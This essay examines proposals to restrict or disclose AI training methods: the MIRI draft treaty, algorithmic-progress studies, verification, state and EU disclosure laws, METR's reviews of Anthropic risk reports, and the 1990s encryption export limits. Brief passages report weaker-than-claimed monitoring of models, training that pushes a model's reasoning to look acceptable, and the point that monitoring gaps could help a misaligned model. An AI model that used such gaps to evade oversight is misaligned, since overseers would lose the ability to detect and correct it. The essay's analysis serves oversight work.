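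| Training between 10^22 FLOP and these limits | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using approved techniques only |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute that the draft would allow. The draft also limits further training because nobody can recall released weights, but governments might still prevent large modifications to them. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 added about 5% to the cost of V3, or very roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have been over this limit or close to it.

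An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in about four years, and the same 16 chips could then train it in a week.

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden drops in the compute needed than about a steady decline, which at least gives regulators time to lower the cap. They cite an estimate that the Transformer architecture alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that some approach other than deep learning could need few chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few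 months, and rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
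- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Some research in these categories would be *controlled*, meaning that scientists could continue it under monitoring. The rest would be prohibited, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could keep using existing models. Exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations could allow training above the cap.

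### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body below it, with a research division, would decide what research counts as restricted and which restricted work to prohibit. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold or a research boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

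The technical body would also keep a list of approved techniques, which may matter more than the definitions. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the list, so if the United States and China disagreed about a new method, nobody could legally use it at that scale. But for smaller experiments, either country could stop the technical body from extending the ban to a new kind of research.

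The MIRI draft has a rule for deadlock, but a rival proposal leaves such disputes to negotiation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would see all of each other's AI research and discuss what to ban. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. It uses an example from the plan, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job from little data. The method would have great economic value, so the two governments might well disagree about banning it.

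### Whether a compute cap slows research by itself

Governments would not need to restrict research separately if a compute cap already prevented the experiments it requires. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. These were leading open models at release, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, the study added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

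Many innovations took very little compute to develop. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, in several cases because they only perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test is enough. Such tests can still require many chips. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many GPUs, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

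Barnett then counted how many innovations would have stayed within hypothetical caps. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The results also show why the MIRI draft needs a research ban. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, so researchers could have developed about half of these innovations without being monitored.

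A cap may have more effect in future. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

The study has large gaps, some of which Barnett points out. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at scale, so the real compute use was higher, but researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. The sample also excludes proprietary methods and all post-training, so it does not show how much compute it took to discover o1's method. The study gives every innovation equal weight, although half the innovations could account for a tenth of the progress or nearly all of it.

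Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated those weights in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

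They found most of the missing factor by increasing the scale. Let *f(C)* be the *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method, defined so that the new method needs only *C/f(C)* to match the old method at compute *C*. Suppose that error, above the floor that no amount of compute removes, falls as *aC^(−α)* with the old method and *bC^(−β)* with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

*f(C)* = (*a/b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α/β*).

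If *α* and *β* are equal, the new method saves by the same factor at every scale. If *β* is larger, the saving grows with compute. For example, if *α/β* is 0.75, a thousand times more compute makes the saving 5.6 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute saved by using transformers instead of LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, grew from about 8-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated a saving of about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level they used for 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could reconstruct. That total was 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate.

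The extrapolation is long because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Even with a 25% change in the estimated difference between the exponents, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute may slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. The Transformer is consistent with both this inference and Barnett's result, though the two seem to conflict. Its inventors needed only eight GPUs, but much of its value appeared in training runs hundreds of times larger than all their experiments combined. A compute cap would probably not have prevented the invention, but it might have kept people from finding out how good it was.

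### What a leaked method is worth to a small developer

If gains depend on scale, a leaked method helps a small developer less than a large one. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20 for a developer training with 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands at the frontier. For the small developer, the compute requirement in the delay formula therefore falls more slowly each year than the usual estimates, and catching up takes longer.

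But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred-millionth of the MIRI draft's cap. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times the compute at which the study found its largest gains, so a leak of this kind would be worth nearly as much to DeepSeek as to a leading American company. Because the gains depend on scale, there is some protection against amateurs but very little against the well-funded foreign companies that export controls target.

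Post-training methods may be valuable even to small developers. The study doesn't cover them, but it cites an estimate that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Adding reasoning training to an existing model also takes little compute, as R1 showed. So where good open weights are available, a leaked post-training recipe is probably more dangerous in a small developer's hands than a leaked pre-training recipe.

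### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A training method can be short enough to remember, whereas stealing a model's weights requires moving about a terabyte of data out of the developer's computers. An employee who knows that rewarding a model for correct answers to hard, checkable problems is effective can take that knowledge to their next job without copying a file. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Scher expects that even if leading developers published and leaked nothing, others could still learn what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

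Other people can also rediscover a training method, but not a particular set of weights. To prevent rediscovery, a government has to restrict research into such methods, which is much more intrusive than keeping a known method secret.

Stolen weights go out of date, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. It also lets people build more capable models without exceeding a compute cap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. They list the burden of protecting methods as an open question, including how much secure facilities slow down the people who work in them.

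A simple model gives some idea of what perfect protection could achieve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower whose capability *F_B* grows through its own research *R* and through knowledge that spreads from a leader at capability *F*:

*dF_B/dt* = *R* + *δ*(*F* − *F_B*).

Here *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 0.11 in Gan's example. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If *δ* is zero and nothing else changes, the equation gives about 20 months. Removing diffusion adds only about eight months because its contribution shrinks anyway as the gap closes. These estimates depend on a lag and a catch-up time that Gan took from a scenario, and no real security programme would reduce leakage to zero.

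### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Scher and colleagues at MIRI look for precedents mainly in American nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material "born secret", meaning that it is secret by default, even when private citizens produce it, until the government decides that publication is safe. The National Nuclear Security Administration now makes the everyday decisions about what counts as secret, and the research division they propose would have a similar job. It is unsettled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Secrecy rules came into conflict with free speech again in the 1990s, over encryption.

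The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies place secrecy orders on patent applications in any field with national security implications. An order can forbid the inventor to disclose, publish or use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the Act depends on inventors filing applications. A company that keeps its training recipe as a trade secret never files one, and a researcher who posts a paper online doesn't have to either.

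The deemed export rule is probably the closest existing tool for controlling training methods. It needs no treaty, and it requires a licence before an American organisation shares controlled technology with a foreign person, even inside the United States. Because many employees of AI companies have strong international ties, the rule would affect those companies directly and could divide research teams by nationality.

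Scher and colleagues at MIRI also cite milder precedents. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, so they had less reason to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues expect that AI researchers might need similar support if a treaty put them out of work.

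The nuclear comparison is imperfect because governments built the first atomic bombs in secret, while AI researchers have published their methods for decades. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A bomb also needs fissile material, which states can guard. Scher and colleagues admit that prohibiting research is challenging when the know-how is already spread across the private sector. A ban could keep new ideas from spreading, but it could not withdraw published ones such as the Transformer.

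### How inspectors would check compliance

Verification is easier if few people can do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each country would also have an agency to explain the rules, punish violations and contain accidental discoveries.

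Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, from search warrants to sting operations. To find covert projects, Scher relies most on intelligence services and whistleblowers. A whistleblower programme could follow that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher favours automated review of research code and of their models' prompts and answers. The AI reviewer could report only violations, so that foreign inspectors need not read everything else. But it can make mistakes, and a clever developer might trick it.

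Inspectors could also read the code of large training runs and look for unfamiliar methods. A team might invent a method on a small hidden cluster, but it could not use that method on a large monitored cluster without exposing it to inspectors. This is one of the better proposals because it does not require anyone to find the hidden cluster. It fails if the hidden cluster is also large enough for the final training run.

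Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. AI systems that can do AI research would make the problem worse, because a covert project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no human experts whom inspectors could interview or recruit as informants. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

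Under the draft's procedure for surprise inspections, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The consensus requirement is another weakness because, with only the United States and China on the Council, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

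Even imperfect enforcement could deter most researchers, since companies and investors would avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and the yearly rate of progress, measured logarithmically, fell in proportion, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP would take 42 years to become trainable with 10^22, compared with about four years at threefold annual progress. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the remaining researchers could include well-equipped state teams and automated systems. But even halving the rate would add four years, far more than the two to eight months that stricter chip enforcement might add.

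### Objections and replies

The draft's definitions may not work, because it permits research on specific applications and restricts research that advances general abilities, and the two are often impossible to tell apart at the time. Researchers developed both the Transformer and byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces and also appears in Barnett's catalogue, mainly for translation. An official applying the draft in 2016 or 2017 could reasonably have classed both as harmless work on one application. Scher and colleagues would let the research division revise its categories and answer researchers' questions. Scher adds advance review of research plans, but concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The list of approved techniques partly solves this for large runs, but it also delays harmless methods along with dangerous ones.

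A ban could also stop useful safety research. For example, training on human feedback can make a model both better behaved and more useful, so a new method of this kind might be restricted. Scher and colleagues reply that safety research is so far behind that it needs the time a halt would provide. They oppose handing the work to AI systems soon, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it. This worry is reasonable, but it does not show that researchers could learn enough from older models.

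Secrecy also makes outside safety checks harder. *total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 Planned Obsolescence post by an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, describes a recent assessment of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. The post favours the openness of Plan A, in which outsiders could read training code and run the same experiments as a company's researchers, while the weights stayed secure.

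The post admits that such openness would essentially wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. Openness would also give every follower the leader's methods, so it makes sense only if a treaty limits what followers can do with them. Under the MIRI approach, official reviewers have access to controlled research and check results before publication. Independent scientists would see less than under Plan A, and the reviewers might miss problems that a wider group would notice.

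Restricting knowledge to governments and a few companies could concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral control as safeguards. They mainly reply that the current path is worse, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would see the treaty as creating a real danger of abuse to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

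The monitoring would be intrusive. The catalogue includes surveillance software on researchers' work computers, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, though Scher notes that scientists have not found lie detectors reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and prefers whistleblowers and automated checks that protect privacy. A government that wanted the surveillance for other reasons could ignore those preferences.

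Countries also have to find the monitoring worth its cost. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power keeps growing, so the time available to respond to a secret breakthrough falls from 12 months at the start to under six months after two years. With less warning, countries need more monitoring, and in the example an agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. These costs include only the resources used for monitoring, not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors examine a country's most advanced research.

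## Laws that require disclosure: California, New York and the European Union

A developer that keeps its training methods from rivals usually keeps them from regulators and independent researchers too, so they have to rely on what it says about the model. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the largest models to disclose some of what they know, partly to the public and partly to a regulator.

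### What each law requires

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | About 10^23 FLOP for basic duties; over 10^25 for "systemic risk" duties |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
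| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Summary of the training data; copyright contact |
| What the regulator gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; a registration statement that names the company's owners | On request, architecture, training methods, data, compute and test results; incident reports |
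| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Protection for secrets | Developer may redact what it publishes | Developer may redact what it publishes | Officials must keep what they receive confidential |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

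California's law mostly covers how companies manage risk. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to deploy a model, secures unreleased weights and handles models that it uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

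SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose a model's architecture, data, algorithms or training compute. California therefore has no routine way to learn how much compute a model took to train, and each developer works out for itself whether it is over the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it. It must also keep the full text for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

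The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older and more detailed safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

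New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it more closely on California's law. Its main additions are the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, which will give the state a list of the companies that consider themselves covered.

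The EU's law requires much more disclosure about training methods. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers each model's architecture and number of parameters, the training techniques, the reasons for key design choices, where the data came from and how it was cleaned, and the compute and energy used. The European Commission's AI Office can request all of this. Providers must also give a shorter version to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data on an official template. The template requires them to name large public datasets and the websites they took the most data from, but lets them describe licensed data in general terms.

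The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

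The American and European thresholds cover different companies. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below both the American threshold of 10^26 and the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, although the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about two years, so the European rules would cover it for about two years longer than the American ones.

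### What developers withhold

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures how much developers disclose. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on those that did not.

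The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five leading American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The fall overstates the change in behaviour because the researchers revised the indicators and added several secretive companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The total is also a crude guide to policy because each item earns a point whether it mainly helps a regulator or a competitor. Openness is less risky for IBM than for a company whose lead depends on its training methods.

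The index is more useful for finding gaps in the laws. The largest are in California and New York, because neither state requires developers to publish their data sources or compute. The EU requires developers to document both, but the public sees only the data summary.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

A third possible recipient is an outside reviewer who reads the confidential material and publishes a judgement on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good test of this arrangement because METR had access to a fuller version when it reviewed two parts of the report.

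According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the public version disclosed an unreleased model and an eleven-month gap in the safeguards against biological weapons. It also disclosed that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that estimate in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

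Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed mainly because of the limits on what the models could do, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

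The confidential examples thus did not change the conclusion that the risk was low, but they weakened the case that monitoring was keeping it low. Good monitoring may keep the risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low because models are weak, it probably will not stay low. A reader with only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

METR's next review covered the risk that AI systems speed up AI research itself. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed here as well. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator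 implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much wider access for this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews, and examined data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

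The public got that estimate with little of the evidence behind it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR still acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

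Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared confidential information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators found that the published report included everything important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The heavy redactions came when METR moved from studying how models behave to studying how fast a company's research is moving and why, which both regulators and competitors want to know.

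A reviewer can also catch weak reasoning that is in plain view. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

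Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's published criticisms are evidence against the suspicion that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. The objection about access is harder to answer, because neither the California nor the New York law gives an outside reviewer a right to see unredacted documents. A company that disliked a review could therefore decline the next one. The EU's power to appoint experts does not depend on the company's agreement.

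### Toner's case for telling governments more

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, warned the US Senate in April 2026 that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information that would help governments and the public understand and reduce risks. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) is mostly about how to prevent Chinese theft of American technology, which was the subject of the hearing.

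The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of information. Architectures, training recipes, full datasets and weights are trade secrets, and forcing American companies to reveal them would damage their competitiveness. Governments mostly need something else:

- the results of tests for capabilities and risks
- the goals and rules that a developer trains its models to follow
- the developer's reasons for thinking its safety measures are sufficient
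- data on how far AI is automating the company's own research
- reports from whistleblowers

Toner sees little overlap between this list and the trade secrets, and would decide who receives information based on how sensitive it is. Results of tests related to biological or nuclear weapons could go straight to the federal government. An auditor could examine commercially sensitive material inside the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. The government could compel disclosure without a new transparency law by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry.

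Toner adds that secrets held by a company are already at risk. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. Any disclosure should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the existing risk of theft, and a copy in a classified government system may add little.

The distinction works well for four of the five items. A rival who hears that a model failed a safety test learns almost nothing about how to build one. The exception is the fourth item, automation of research. Toner wants companies to be more open about it, but seven months later Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the subject.

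### The case against detailed disclosure

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that those redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants to slow the spread of capabilities. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, explaining how would help every competitor, including those outside the reach of American disclosure laws.

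Even a small disclosure can reveal an algorithmic secret, which Toner notes may fit in a single sentence. Rivals learned from OpenAI's brief announcement of o1 that its approach worked, and DeepSeek matched the model four months later. The EU asks for this kind of information when it requests "key design choices".

Disclosure can also help attackers. A description of the conversations a safety filter misses shows people how to avoid the filter. Evidence of weak monitoring could help a criminal or a disloyal employee, and if it reached a model's training data, it could help a misaligned model. Anthropic could safely disclose its safeguard gap in August partly because the gap had ended in April.

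These arguments are strong against publication but much weaker against confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor. The main objection to confidential disclosure is that a regulator holding the training methods of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. The EU reduces this risk by having companies keep the documentation until the AI Office asks for it.

Secrecy also loses value over time. Rivals matched GPT-2, GPT-4 and o1 within about a year, so letting redactions expire after a year or two would usually do developers little harm. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but sets no date for releasing it.

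### Sorting training information by use

The dispute becomes narrower when each kind of information is taken separately.

| Information | Help to someone copying the model | Help to someone overseeing it | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, settings and training recipe | Large | Small, except where a method itself creates a risk | Auditor, if anyone |
| Full training data | Large | Moderate | Auditor |
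| Summary of data sources | Some | Large, for copyright and for spotting leaked test questions | Public |
| Training compute | Some; reveals the budget required | Large; decides which rules apply | Regulator, perhaps the public |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Small | Large | Public in summary, government in detail |
| Rules the model is trained to follow | Small | Large | Public |
| Gaps in safeguards and monitoring | Small, but useful to attackers | Large | Regulator and auditor at once, public after repair |
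| Speed of automated research | Small | Large | Public |
| Causes of that speed | Large | Large | Auditor and regulator |

Some information that serves both purposes can be disclosed in part. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed while most of the evidence on the causes stayed private. Training compute is a single number, and a rival that learns it still has to work out the training method. A government that regulates by compute threshold has a very strong case for requiring developers to disclose that number, at least confidentially. Oddly, California and New York do not require this.

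A developer can also reveal that it used a risky method without explaining how it did so. For example, an overseer who reads a model's chain of thought needs to know whether the training methods pushed the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, the danger OpenAI raised with o1. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic admitted in the August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Neither admission would help a competitor much, and without them an outsider would probably trust the models' stated reasoning more than it deserves.

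## Encryption export controls in the 1990s: a numerical limit and a free speech challenge

The closest precedent for controlling software with a numerical threshold is the US limit on encryption exports. For most of the 1990s, US companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Within a few years, faster computers had made that limit hard to defend. Meanwhile, a graduate student sued over whether the government could require a licence to publish code at all.

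### Key length and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message with a *key*, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. A key of *n* bits (binary digits) can take 2^*n* values. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another, and on average finds the right one halfway through. At *r* keys a second, this *brute-force search* takes an average of

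*T* = 2^(*n* − 1) / *r* seconds.

Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. Compared with that number, there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys and about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys.

The US government treated encryption as a munition because its spread would make foreign communications harder to read. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the Bush administration reached an agreement on 17 July 1992 with the Software Publishers Association, which expected annual sales of encryption software to exceed $5 billion within five years. Under the agreement, the State Department would permit exports of programs that used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with keys of about 40 bits. Critics quoted in Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* said such short keys would create "a false sense of security".

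Around the start of 1997, the Clinton administration began allowing exports with 56-bit keys if the exporter promised *key recovery*, a way for law enforcement to decrypt the messages. Most computer companies rejected that condition, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. By 1999 the government had dropped it. After a single technical review, companies could then export 56-bit products anywhere except to seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

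### How code-breakers overtook each limit

In January 1997 RSA offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. On 28 January Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the message encrypted with a 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours, using about 250 idle university workstations. Goldberg (1997) reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that the message read "This is why you should use a longer key". Two weeks later a group led by Germano Caronni, a student in Zurich, broke the message encrypted with a 48-bit key using 3,500 computers, according to Neumann (1997) in *48-bit RC5 bites the dust*.

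The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977, used 56-bit keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, spent less than a year and under $250,000 building a machine to break it. Government officials had said that breaking a single DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF's machine did it in 56 hours, finishing on 15 July 1998, according to EFF's publisher, O'Reilly (1998). Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999).

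The search speeds below come from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. A search may find the key early, so the last column gives the average time at each speed, calculated with the formula.

| Date | Key length | Searchers | Time taken | Keys per second | Average time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 4.5 million | 34 hours |
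| 28 January 1997 | 40 bits | Goldberg | 3.5 hours | 28 million | 5.5 hours |
| 10 February 1997 | 48 bits | Caronni's group | 13 days | 144 million | 11 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers with up to 14,000 machines a day | 96 days | 4.8 billion | 87 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers | 39 days | 19 billion | 22 days |
| 15 July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 89 billion | 4.7 days |
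| 19 January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and volunteers | 22 hours | 199 billion | 2.1 days |

EFF's machine could have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds on average. A small nonprofit could already break 56-bit encryption in days when the government allowed the export of 56-bit products without key recovery.

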